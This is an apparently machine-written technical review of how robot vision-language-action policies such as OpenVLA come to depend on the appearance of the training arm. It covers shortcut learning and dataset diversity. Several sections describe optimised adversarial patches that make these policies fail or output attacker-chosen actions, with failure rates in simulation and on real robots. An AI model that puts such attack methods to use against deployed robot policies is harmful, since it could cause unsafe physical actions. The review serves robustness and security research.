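# Embodiment-specific representation bias in robot learning: how policies come to depend on the look of the robot they were trained on

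## How robot policies learn from camera images, and what it means to depend on the arm's appearance

A robot policy is a learned function that turns camera images, and often a written instruction and joint readings, into commands for a robot. The robot's embodiment is its body, including its arm, joints, gripper and appearance. A policy has embodiment-specific representation bias if its visual features, and through them its actions, depend on how the robot looked in the training images. With such a policy, repainting the arm could change how the robot reaches for a cup, even if the cup, the table and the arm's mechanics stay the same.

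The idea that robot policies depend on the arm's appearance drew attention through security research. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) optimised adversarial patches only to disturb a robot's actions, but the patches came out looking like robot arm joints. Choosing between the several possible explanations for this resemblance requires some knowledge of how a policy turns an image into a movement, and a definition of "dependence" that an experiment can test.

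### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task by remote control while a computer records, several times a second, the camera images and the person's commands. Training then fits the policy to the recordings, a method called behavioural cloning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, give the objective, which for a single task comes to

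$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};T),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $D$ the set of demonstrations, $o_{\le t}$ the sensor readings up to time $t$, $T$ the task and $a_t$ the demonstrator's action. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the policy's output moves away from $a_t$.

The objective doesn't measure how the policy arrives at the right action, so any pattern in the image that predicts the demonstrator's command will lower the loss, whether it is the rim of the cup or the colour of the robot's elbow. Machine-learning researchers call a pattern a shortcut when it predicts the right action in the training data but has nothing to do with the task and misleads the policy elsewhere.

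### From image to action

Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers build them by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from huge numbers of internet images and texts, and training it further to output robot actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open 7-billion-parameter model of the same name, which is a good example because its only inputs are one image of 224 by 224 pixels and an instruction.

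The visual encoder cuts the image into 256 small squares and turns each square into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the square's content. OpenVLA in fact runs two encoders side by side. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the division of labour: DINOv2, which learned from images without text, captures fine geometry, while SigLIP, which learned from image and text pairs, captures meaning. OpenVLA joins the two vectors for each square, and a small network called the projector converts them into the format that a language model, Llama 2, takes in alongside the words of the instruction. Llama 2 then produces seven tokens, which decode into an action:

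$$a=(\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta\alpha,\ \Delta\beta,\ \Delta\gamma,\ g)$$

The first three numbers are changes in the gripper's position, the next three are changes in its rotation, and the last opens or closes it. Each number falls into one of 256 bins, which evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions. Because the first six numbers are changes, their correct values depend on where the gripper is at that moment.

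The seven-number format is common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA that replaces the bins with continuous values and, in simulation, outputs eight steps at once. The model in *$\pi_0$* (2024) outputs fifty steps at once and pads every action to 18 numbers, enough for two arms, two grippers and a mobile base.

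Developers of ordinary vision-language models often freeze the visual encoder to preserve its general-purpose features. OpenVLA reports that, on real tasks with a Franka arm, policies with a frozen encoder succeeded in 47.0% of trials, against 69.7% when training could change every part of the model. (Each figure comes from 33 trials, with a standard error of about 7 points, and the tests used a slightly smaller version of the model with SigLIP as its only visual encoder.) The paper suggests that the pretrained encoder may miss fine spatial detail. Training the encoder matters for the bias because it reshapes the general-purpose features using robot images, most of which contain a robot.

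### Cameras and joint readings

How much of the robot appears in an image depends on where the camera is. A third-person camera, placed away from the robot, shows the arm together with the workspace. A wrist camera is mounted on the arm near the gripper, so its view moves with the hand and includes little of the arm. Repainting the forearm would therefore change a large part of a third-person image but hardly anything in a wrist image. OpenVLA's training data included only datasets with at least one third-person camera, so the policy learned almost entirely from views in which the arm is prominent.

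Policies also differ in whether they receive proprioception, the robot's own measurements of its joint positions and gripper state.

| Policy | Camera images | Joint readings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | one, third-person | no |
| OpenVLA-OFT, full version | third-person and wrist | yes |
| π0 | two or three, mostly including wrist views | yes |

OpenVLA therefore gets information about the arm's current position only from the camera image. A policy can still perform well with this limitation. On the LIBERO benchmark, Kim and colleagues measured 95.3% average success for a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a single third-person image and no joint readings, and 97.1% after adding both a wrist image and joint state. Because they added both inputs at once, the 1.8-point gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

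It is unclear whether joint readings free a policy from having to look at its arm. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) reports that current models take in these readings in different ways. π0.5 (a successor to π0) receives them as text in the prompt, OpenVLA-OFT as an extra item in the language model's input, and Nvidia's GR00T N1 directly at the module that produces actions. The paper also cites studies in which joint state came to dominate vision, so that a policy continued the motions of a task after visibly failing at it. Kim and colleagues saw something like this in RDT-1B, another VLA model, which missed a bowl and went on to pour ingredients where the bowl should have been. *VLANeXt Family* (2026), a comparison of VLA designs, got its best results from feeding joint state to the vision-language model, and hypothesizes that feeding it straight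 to the action module makes predictions rely less on images. If that is right, joint readings could make a policy less sensitive to its arm's appearance simply by making it less sensitive to the whole image, which is not obviously an improvement.

### Three collections of robot data

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Liu and colleagues built it to study robots that learn tasks one after another, but VLA researchers mostly use it as a general test of manipulation. They use four sets of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Every task uses a simulated Franka Emika Panda, so the data for fine-tuning a policy on LIBERO includes many objects, such as bowls and cabinets, but only one type of arm.

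*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) is a real-world counterpart. It holds 60,096 trajectories (50,365 human demonstrations and 9,731 runs of a scripted pick-and-place program) from 24 environments, many of them toy kitchens. The setup had four cameras: one fixed over the robot's shoulder, two that the collectors moved to new positions every 50 trajectories, and one on the wrist. Walke and colleagues used only the over-the-shoulder view for their own policies. The scenes and objects vary, and the viewpoint varies somewhat if one uses all the cameras, but the arm is always a WidowX 250, a small and fairly cheap model.

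*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. The mix is uneven, with Franka arms accounting for the most datasets and the most distinct scenes, and the xArm and Google's mobile robot contributing the most trajectories. OpenVLA was trained on about 970,000 trajectories filtered from this pool.

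To train their own policies on the pooled data, O'Neill and colleagues took one camera view per dataset and converted all actions to the seven-number format. They did not align the coordinate frames, and the numbers stand for absolute positions in some datasets and for relative positions or velocities in others. The same seven numbers can therefore produce very different motions on different robots. A policy trained on this data has to infer which robot it is controlling, and the arm's appearance is an obvious clue, so some sensitivity to it may be a sensible solution to the training problem.

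### An intervention that isolates appearance

The cleanest way to define the bias is by an experiment: hold the scene, the arm's pose and the task fixed, change only what the arm looks like, and measure how much the action changes. As a formula,

$$B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,q,\ell)}\Big[d\big(\pi(I(s,q,e),q,\ell),\ \pi(I(s,q,e'),q,\ell)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the scene (objects, background, lighting and camera position), $q$ is the arm's pose, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The training arm's appearance is $e$, and $e'$ is some other appearance. $I(s,q,e)$ is the image the camera would produce for a given scene, pose and appearance. The policy also receives $q$ as joint readings, but OpenVLA doesn't use them, so its version of the expression omits that input. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many situations.

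The distance $d$ needs some care, since a centimetre and a degree are not comparable. Wang and colleagues offer a usable recipe, which they apply to the gap between a policy's output and the correct action. Adapted to compare two outputs $a$ and $a'$ of the same policy, it is

$$d(a,a')=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the largest departure from $a_i$ that the permitted range allows. The result runs from 0 (identical actions) to 1 (every number as far off as it can be). Models such as π0, which generate actions from random noise, should get the same noise both times, or else $B$ will pick up their ordinary variation.

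A positive $B$ still doesn't show that a policy is especially sensitive to the arm's appearance, because policies also react to unfamiliar appearances elsewhere in the image. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) changed the look of the table under a real robot and found that success fell by 4% on average with new plain colours and by 25% with new patterns. A fair test compares the effect of repainting the arm with the effect of repainting a similar area of something else.

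Replacing the arm with a different one is a popular test of whether a policy depends on the arm's appearance, but it is weaker than repainting the arm, which leaves the required commands unchanged. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call a change visual if it alters the images and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do, and they class a new robot arm as both. If a policy fails on the new arm, the cause may be the arm's appearance, or its different reach and grip, which require different commands.

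Li and colleagues came close to the ideal experiment by covering a robot's arm in gift wrap. In simulation, they had noticed that the success rate of Octo-Base, a policy trained on Open X-Embodiment data, ranged from 0% to 29.3% depending on the virtual arm's colouring. So they wrapped the arm of a real Google robot, whose camera is on its head, in several patterned papers and had it pick up a Coke can. Octo-Base's success rate dropped from 29.3% to zero. RT-1-X, another policy trained on the same collection, dropped from 76% to 52%. Li and colleagues conclude that Octo-Base is the more sensitive of the two. It did lose a larger proportion of its success, but the losses in percentage points are similar (29 and 24), and Octo-Base could not have dropped further. The experiment also measured success rather than the change in action, so $B$ can't be calculated from it. Still, both policies got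 worse when the arm's appearance changed and its mechanics stayed essentially the same.

### Encoding, dependence and harm

People often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a policy's features encode the arm, that its actions depend on the arm's appearance, and that this dependence is harmful.

The usual tool for testing what a model encodes is a linear probe. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes the method, which is to feed recorded observations through the model, store the internal activations, and fit a linear function from them to some quantity of interest. If the function fits new data well, the features contain that quantity in an easily readable form. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) probed several frozen encoders that had never trained on LIBERO. The probe recovered the state of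 the gripper end of the arm from the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, with an $R^2$ of 0.988, and the arm's joints with 0.896, where 1 is perfect. The figures were lower in RoboTwin, a two-armed simulation with randomised scenes, at 0.761 and 0.643.

So an encoder can represent the arm's pose very well before any policy has used it. This is weak evidence of bias, because a good description of the image will include the arm. The same probes recovered the state of the objects in LIBERO slightly better (0.994), and that isn't considered a bias toward those objects. The probes also measure pose rather than appearance, so they do not test whether the readout would still work if the arm were repainted.

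A policy can encode the arm's colour without depending on it, as a toy example shows. Suppose an encoder reduces each image to two numbers: $z_1$, the distance in centimetres from gripper to cup, and $z_2$, which is 0 for a white arm and 1 for an orange one. The policy moves the gripper $0.2z_1+wz_2$ centimetres towards the cup, where $w$ is a weight fixed in training. With the cup 10 centimetres away, a white arm moves 2 centimetres. If $w=0$, an orange arm also moves 2 centimetres, so $B$ is zero even though a probe could read the arm's colour from $z_2$ without error.

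Now let $w=0.01$. The orange arm moves 2.01 centimetres, so the action does depend on colour, but the robot still picks up the cup. The dependence does harm only with a value like $w=-3$, which makes the orange gripper back away from the cup. Dependence can be harmless in real policies too. Wang and colleagues point out that moving one of OpenVLA's outputs into a neighbouring bin shifts the action by only about 0.007, with minimal effect on what the robot achieves. They also observe that errors tend to grow over the course of a task, so a small push in the same direction at every step could still cause a missed grasp. Comparing single actions therefore cannot show whether the dependence is harmful, and one has to let the robot finish the task and count the failures.

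## Adversarial patches that resemble robot arms

An adversarial patch is a small image that an attacker optimises to make a model fail whenever the patch is in view. The attacker can paste it into the camera image, or print it and leave it on the table. Wang and colleagues posted their work on such patches in November 2024 and presented it at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in 2025. They were studying security, and they discuss the patches' resemblance to robot arms in only one paragraph near the end. They measured robot failures extensively but give much less evidence about what the policies had learned.

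### What the patches were optimised to do

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to OpenVLA's parameters and can therefore calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the policy's output. They define three attack goals in terms of the seven-number action.

The first goal was to move the policy's output as far as possible from the correct action. The second was to make the gripper move in the wrong direction, which involves only the three numbers for its position. The third was to produce a chosen action. The attacker picks one of the seven numbers and a value for it, such as zero movement along one axis, and optimises the patch until the policy outputs that value. For comparison, the team also made simpler patches that only had to make the output wrong by any amount.

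The resemblance is interesting because none of these objectives included the arm or rewarded a patch for looking like a robot or hiding one. The arm could influence the patches only through the training images, where it is nearly always visible, and through whatever OpenVLA had already learned.

Each patch also had to work across many images and instructions, and at different tilts and rotations, so a pattern that confused the policy about one particular bowl would have been of little use.

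### Failure rates in simulation

In simulation, Wang and colleagues attacked four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on a different LIBERO task set. They made some patches from LIBERO-Long images, using the version fine-tuned on that set, and others from BridgeData V2 images, using the base OpenVLA model. Each patch covered 5% of the image. During testing, they kept each patch at a fixed position for each task set, chosen to avoid covering the objects the robot needed.

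With no patch, the policies failed 23.5% of the time on average, and a patch of random noise raised this only to 28.3%. The optimised patches did far more damage, as these failure rates (in %) show:

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 |
| Large action error, from LIBERO images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong direction, from LIBERO images | 100 | 83.4 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
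| Large action error, from BridgeData V2 images | 85.9 | 49.5 | 32.1 | 60.5 |
| Wrong direction, from BridgeData V2 images | 86.4 | 42.7 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

(The action-error rows are for patches that targeted the three position numbers.)

The plainer patches made from LIBERO images also caused failure in every trial, even though they produced smaller action errors. So the choice of objective mattered less than one might expect, at least once a patch was strong enough to make every trial fail.

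Patches designed to produce a chosen action had more varied effects. Those made from LIBERO images to force one number in the action to zero caused average failure rates between 73.4% and 97.8%, depending on which number they targeted. The weakest targeted a rotation. In one of the failed attacks that Wang and colleagues analysed, the patch was meant to hold a rotation at zero while the robot picked up a bowl, but the task didn't require that rotation, so the robot still completed it.

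Other groups have since reproduced the main result. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) remade the action-error and wrong-direction patches for OpenVLA and measured an average failure rate of about 97% for each (*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*). Wang, Xu and Li (2026) re-ran both attacks and the chosen-action attack on OpenVLA and found failure rates of at least 90% in every LIBERO task set (*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*).

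The random-noise comparison has held up less well. In tests by Xu and colleagues, noise patches of about the same size raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25% to 47%, whereas the original paper found an increase of about 5 percentage points. The position of the patch may explain some of the difference, because Wang and colleagues avoided covering anything important. Either way, any conspicuous patch seems to disrupt OpenVLA fairly easily, so some of the damage from an arm-like patch may be unrelated to its resemblance to an arm.

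The effect also extends to two newer VLA models, π0.5 and SmolVLA. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) optimised a separate action-error patch for each model and showed the patch only intermittently. When it appeared ten times per run, success on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 54.4% to 26.0% for π0.5 and from 41.4% to 6.2% for SmolVLA.

Moving an existing patch to an unrelated model is harder. Wang and colleagues pasted their OpenVLA patches into images for LLaRA, another VLA model, in a different simulator. The failure rate rose by 1 to 15 percentage points, depending on the patch and task difficulty. This increase is small compared with OpenVLA's near-total failure, and it fits their description of the patches as model-specific.

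### The test on a real robot

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues used a UR10e, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots, with a two-finger gripper and one webcam fixed at a shoulder view. The tasks included putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. Over 100 trials, attacks with a printed action-error patch succeeded just over 43% of the time. With that many trials, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

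The team excluded cases where the policy failed without a patch. This sensibly avoids blaming the patch for tasks the robot couldn't do, but it makes the baseline look perfect. A policy that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt even without a patch, so ordinary unreliability could account for some of the 43%. Repeated trials with and without the patch give a cleaner comparison. Wang, Xu and Li ran such trials on a physical WidowX arm with a wrong-direction patch. The policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without the patch and 5 of 20 with it, which shows that the vulnerability also exists outside simulation.

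None of these failure rates says much about why the patches work. For that, the original paper relies on what they look like.

### The inference from the patch to the policy

Wang and colleagues printed a selection of their patches, made for different targets from both simulated and real images. They observed that some bore "a striking resemblance to the structural joints of a robotic arm". From this they moved to a hypothesis about training. They didn't set it out as a formal argument, but it needs roughly these steps:

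1. Some of the optimised patches look like the joints of a robot arm.
2. An optimised patch tends to take on the look of whatever the model relies on.
3. The models learned from a single robot, seen from a restricted set of camera positions.
4. Therefore the models' visual features are biased toward the look of that robot.

The authors only "hypothesize" that the restricted views "may" induce the bias. They also worry that policies with such a bias might generalise poorly outside the laboratory. The patch experiments don't test that, since they never change the robot's appearance or compare one training set with a more varied one.

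### How good is the resemblance?

The resemblance was judged by eye. The paper doesn't report how many patches looked like arms, or compare the failure rates for arm-like patches with those for the others. That comparison would have been useful because, if patches that look nothing like an arm are just as effective, the resemblance isn't necessary for the attack to work.

People are also good at finding familiar shapes in noisy pictures, especially when they know what to look for. The joints of a robot arm are not very distinctive (mostly rounded blocks and cylinders with strong edges), and anyone who has spent months looking at images of robots is primed to notice them. A better test would mix these patches with ones made against models trained without any images of robots, and ask people who don't know which patches are which to describe what they see.

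Still, at least some of these patches probably do resemble a robot, both to people and in the visual encoder's features. Xu and colleagues thought that all the patches they generated, including their remakes of the originals, had an arm-like structure, although they too were judging by eye and knew the earlier claim. More usefully, Wang, Xu and Li compared the encoder's features numerically and found strongly robot-like features at the location of an action-error patch.

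### Why an optimised patch might look like anything

It is less obvious that a patch should look like what the model relies on. A very simple policy shows why this could happen. Suppose it computes one action number as a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses,

$$a=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and $w_i$ is the weight that training has given to that pixel. Pasting a patch with brightnesses $p_i$ over a region $P$ changes the action by

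$$\Delta a=\sum_{i\in P} w_i\,(p_i-x_i)$$

To maximize $a$, the attacker makes a pixel white wherever its weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. The best patch is therefore a black-and-white picture of the policy's weights. If training had arranged those weights in the shape of an elbow joint, the patch would look like one, even though nothing in the attack specifies that shape.

OpenVLA is much more complex than this. Its response to a pixel depends on all the other pixels, and optimising a patch can push the model's internal features to values that no ordinary scene produces. A patch therefore shows a pattern that the policy is very sensitive to, but the policy may make little use of it in normal operation.

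The same patch also has to work across tasks. A pattern that interferes with finding a carrot is useless when the task is to open a drawer, but the arm is involved in every task. Optimisation would therefore tend to favour arm-like patterns, even if the policy relied just as heavily on the carrot whenever there was one to pick up. So an arm-like patch isn't evidence that the policy relies more on the arm than on the objects.

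Wang and colleagues tried to weaken their patches with JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, blurring and added noise, but the attacks survived most of these treatments. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on very fine texture, which would fit an arm-like shape but also any other bold pattern.

Looking inside the model is a more direct approach. Horiba and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found several features whose activity rose and fell as they switched a patch on and off. They then suppressed the feature most closely tied to the patch whenever a detector flagged an attack. This raised the success rate of π0.5 under the heavier attack only from 26.0% to 32.4%, so that feature alone explains little of the damage. A next step would be to check whether the same features respond to a real arm.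 If they do, the second step of the inference would have some support that doesn't depend on human visual judgment.

### The toaster patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set a well-known precedent in image classification with a sticker that caused classifiers to report a toaster. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker is a swirl of bright, metallic-looking colour that resembles a distorted toaster.

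Brown and colleagues' toaster patch also resembled something the model had learned to detect, but they had optimised it to raise the probability of the "toaster" label across random images, positions, sizes and rotations, so a toaster-like result is hardly surprising. The objective for the robot patch concerned only movements, which makes the patch's arm-like look a more interesting finding about the model. It is also harder to interpret, because we can't tell from the objective what the arm-like pattern is for.

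People disagree even about whether the toaster patch looks like a toaster. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, states that the patch "does not look like a real object". That description is also fair, because the judgement depends on how strict one is about resemblance.

Brown and colleagues also ran two comparisons relevant to robot arms. A pasted-in picture of a real toaster fooled the classifiers much less often than their optimised patches did. When they constrained a patch to stay close to a tie-dye pattern with a peace-sign outline, it kept much of its effectiveness. A strong patch therefore didn't need to look much like a toaster to a person, and that resemblance alone wasn't enough to make a patch strong. Their explanation is that a classifier has to choose one label for a scene containing several objects, so it learns to pick out the most salient, and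 the patch is far more salient than any real object.

A robot version of these comparisons would paste in a plain photograph of an arm joint, an equally striking photograph of something else, and an optimised patch that is not allowed to look like a robot. The original robot study had only random noise as a control. Comparing against noise can show that optimisation matters, but not that resemblance to an arm does. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later included a plain picture of an arm among its comparisons.

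### The training robot, or any robot?

Even if the patches look like arms and work because the policy uses features of an arm, that would not show that the policy is biased toward the particular robot it was trained on.

The patch experiments add something arm-like to the scene and leave the real arm unchanged, whereas embodiment-specific representation bias concerns how a policy responds when the real arm looks different. A policy that could find any robot arm in an image, whatever its make or colour, would have zero bias, because repainting the arm wouldn't change the policy's actions. An arm-like patch could still fool this policy into detecting a second arm. A policy that recognises a wider range of arms might even be easier to fool in this way.

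The claim about training on "a single robotic system" is also only partly right. It fits the data used to make each patch, since LIBERO and BridgeData V2 each show a single type of arm. But the base OpenVLA model, which Wang and colleagues attacked using BridgeData V2 images, had trained on many robots. The LIBERO versions started from that same model and were then fine-tuned only on Franka data.

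If a patch exploits the look of one robot, it should work less well on a policy that controls another. Patches made from BridgeData V2 images, which show a WidowX, were weaker against the Franka policies in LIBERO. The wrong-direction patch caused an average failure rate of 61%, compared with 93% for the one made from LIBERO images. But the two patches also differ in whether the images were real or simulated and in which version of the model the team used for the optimisation, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

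The real-robot test, however, hints that the policy is sensitive to arms in general, or to any conspicuous patch, rather than to a particular robot's appearance. Wang and colleagues compare the test's result with the 85.9% failure rate, in simulation, of a patch made from BridgeData V2 images. If they printed that patch, then a pattern derived from pictures of a small WidowX disturbed a policy driving a much larger UR10e.

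The missing control is a second robot. Researchers could train otherwise identical policies on two arms that look very different, make patches against each policy, and check whether each patch resembles the arm its policy was trained on and works best against that policy. If the patches all looked like the same generic joint, the case for a bias toward the training robot would be much weaker.

Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the bias by training on scenes in which several robots interact. If the bias comes from having few robots and restricted views in the training data, a policy trained on more varied data should yield patches that look less like robot arms, and should be harder to attack with arm-like patches. They did not train such a policy, so their explanation rests on an association between the look of some patches and a feature of the training data that did not vary enough to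 test it.

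## First explanation: the training data holds too few robots and camera positions

Wang and colleagues suspected that narrow training data was to blame but didn't test this by varying the data. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* to find out why policies trained on a million trajectories still fail in slightly unfamiliar settings. Theirs is the most developed version of the narrow-data explanation, supported by a little information theory and by experiments in simulation and on a real arm. They studied generalisation rather than attacks, and the irrelevant factor in their main experiments was camera position, so their findings should be applied to the arm's appearance with some care.

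### Task-relevant and task-irrelevant factors

In their framework, every observation results from factors such as the background, the type and position of the object, the instruction and the type of robot arm. A factor is task-relevant if it causally influences the correct action. When the task is to pick up a cup, the cup's position is relevant but the colour of the wall isn't.

Shortcuts arise when relevant and irrelevant factors vary together in the training data. If the robot in the demonstrations always picks up the cup in front of a blue wall and always opens the drawer in front of a white one, the wall's color predicts the task as well as the instruction does. A policy that ignores the instruction can then reach the same training loss as one that follows it.

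The type of arm is partly relevant and partly not: its mechanics matter to the task, but its paint doesn't.

### What pooled robot data looks like

Xing and colleagues studied 27 of the sub-datasets that make up Open X-Embodiment, a selection that the developers of OpenVLA and π0, among others, have drawn on for training. They passed the first image of each trajectory through DINOv2 and SigLIP, the two encoders in OpenVLA, and scored each sub-dataset's diversity as

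$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-k\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\big]}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the feature vectors of two randomly chosen images and $k$ is a constant, set to 20. A sub-dataset of identical images scores 1, and the score rises as the images become less alike.

All the sub-datasets scored far below ordinary image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, which was designed to be varied, scored several orders of magnitude lower. I'd trust the ranking more than the ratio, because the exponential in the score exaggerates these gaps. Raising the squared distance between images from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, multiplies the score by about 3,000.

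Scene counts also support this explanation. *DROID* (2024) reports that its dataset covers 564 scenes, while all of Open X-Embodiment had about 300 at the time.

The sub-datasets also have little in common with each other, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. On a two-dimensional map of image features, the robot sub-datasets form separate clusters, whereas ordinary image collections overlap. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks are shared between sub-datasets. Some sub-datasets are fragmented internally too. In one from a Berkeley laboratory, human activity changed the background over time, and the tasks happened to change along with it.

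Since laboratories often use different robots, the arm is one difference between the islands. The feature vectors describe whole images, though, so this analysis can't show how much of the separation comes from the arm and how much from tables, walls and cameras.

Policies seem to respond to these differences. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment in a simulator built by Li and colleagues. They told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge data. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in Google's RT-1 data. The robot, the table and the camera view all differ between the two datasets, and any of them could have triggered the wrong task.

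### How much an irrelevant factor gives away

Xing and colleagues also calculated how strongly relevant and irrelevant factors are associated in a fragmented collection. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H$, which is $\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ equally likely values, and association by mutual information, $I$, which is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about another.

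Suppose a training set consists of two sub-datasets of equal size. Let $u$ be a relevant factor, such as the task, and $v$ an irrelevant one, such as the camera position. Suppose also that the sub-datasets share no tasks or camera positions, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each.

Drawing a random demonstration then amounts to tossing a coin to choose the sub-dataset and drawing a task from it. The task reveals how the coin landed, because no task occurs in both sub-datasets. The total entropy is therefore one bit for the coin plus the average entropy within the sub-datasets:

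$$H(u)=1+\frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2},\qquad H(v)=1+\frac{H(v_1)+H(v_2)}{2}$$

The camera position also reveals the coin, and once we know the coin, it tells us nothing more about the task. So $I(u,v)$ is exactly one bit. Dividing by the average of the two entropies gives the normalised mutual information,

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{2}{2+C/2}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$ is the total diversity within the sub-datasets.

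With one task and one camera position in each sub-dataset, $C=0$ and the result is 1, which means the camera position fully identifies the task. With two tasks and two camera positions in each, all four entropies are 1 bit, so $C=4$ and the result is 0.5. With four tasks and eight camera positions in each, $C=2+2+3+3=10$ and the result is about 0.29.

However, the mutual information never drops below one bit, because the camera position always identifies the sub-dataset. Diversity only makes that bit a smaller share of the whole. This matters if only the cameras become more varied. With one task and eight camera positions per sub-dataset, $C=6$ and the formula gives 0.4, yet the camera position still determines the task. The formula therefore roughly measures the strength of the correlation, not the probability that a policy will learn the shortcut.

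Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on $\bar I$ for sub-datasets that overlap, which shrinks to zero when the overlap is complete. This limit holds if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, but not in general. For example, two laboratories might both own a white arm and an orange arm, and both record the same two tasks, each choosing the arm and the task independently. The first uses the white arm in 90% of its demonstrations and picks up cups in 90%, while the second does each in 10%. The overlap is complete, so the limit is zero, but white arms and cups still mostly occur together, and the true value of $\bar I$ is 0.32. Sharing robots between laboratories is therefore not enough to remove the correlation if the laboratories use them in very different proportions.

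### A correlated arm and a constant arm

This theory applies to irrelevant factors that vary in the training data. Within LIBERO or BridgeData V2 alone, the type of arm never changes. If the arm's appearance is also constant, it has zero entropy and shares no information with the task, so a policy can't use it as a shortcut. The policy could still perform worse when the arm is a new colour, but for a different reason.

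The earlier toy policy, which moves the gripper $0.2z_1+wz_2$ centimetres towards the cup, makes the difference clear. Here $z_2$ is 0 for a white arm and 1 for an orange one. If training minimises the squared error between the demonstrator's movement $a$ and the policy's movement $\hat a$, the gradient for the colour weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat a)\,z_2\big]$$

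If every training arm is white, $z_2$ is always 0, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is also 0 and training leaves $w$ at its initial value. The value $w=-3$, which makes an orange gripper back away from the cup, fits the data as well as $w=0$. The policy has failed to learn that colour makes no difference, rather than learned a false rule about colour.

A second laboratory then adds data from an orange arm that only performs tasks needing larger movements. The policy's movements are initially too small whenever $z_2=1$, so training increases $w$. The policy has now learned a shortcut, which is to make larger movements when the arm is orange.

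In a real network, the same weights process many colours, so training on white arms also changes the response to orange ones. But nothing in the loss pushes that change towards a sensible response.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) formalised this distinction for image classification. In correlation shift, familiar features go with different labels in the test. In diversity shift, the test has features that never occurred in training. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Training on white arms and testing on orange ones gives a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0. If the training data has white arms picking up cups and orange arms opening drawers, and the test swaps the two, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 1.

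Ye and colleagues found that most algorithms designed to improve generalisation beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. On four benchmarks dominated by diversity shift, none of the 15 alternatives they tested raised average accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points. Methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts may therefore do little for a policy trained on only one arm.

This creates a problem for some of Xing and colleagues' advice, which is to hold fixed the factors that are less essential or hard to vary, and to vary the others systematically. Robots are expensive, so the arm is an obvious factor to hold fixed, and they cite Google's Gemini Robotics as a policy whose developers did so. Holding the arm fixed prevents it from becoming a shortcut, but it also removes any training signal that the arm's appearance is irrelevant.

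### Which cue a policy picks

In pooled data, the arm, the background and the camera view may all identify the sub-dataset equally well. Mutual information doesn't determine which of them a policy will use.

Xing and colleagues suggest that policies come to rely on visual features that differ widely between sub-datasets. In a linear model, the initial gradient on a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's covariance with the action, so doubling the distance between two sub-datasets along that feature roughly doubles the gradient. The researchers found that sub-datasets in Open X-Embodiment differ more in their images than in their instructions, which might explain why the policies reached for the Coke can.

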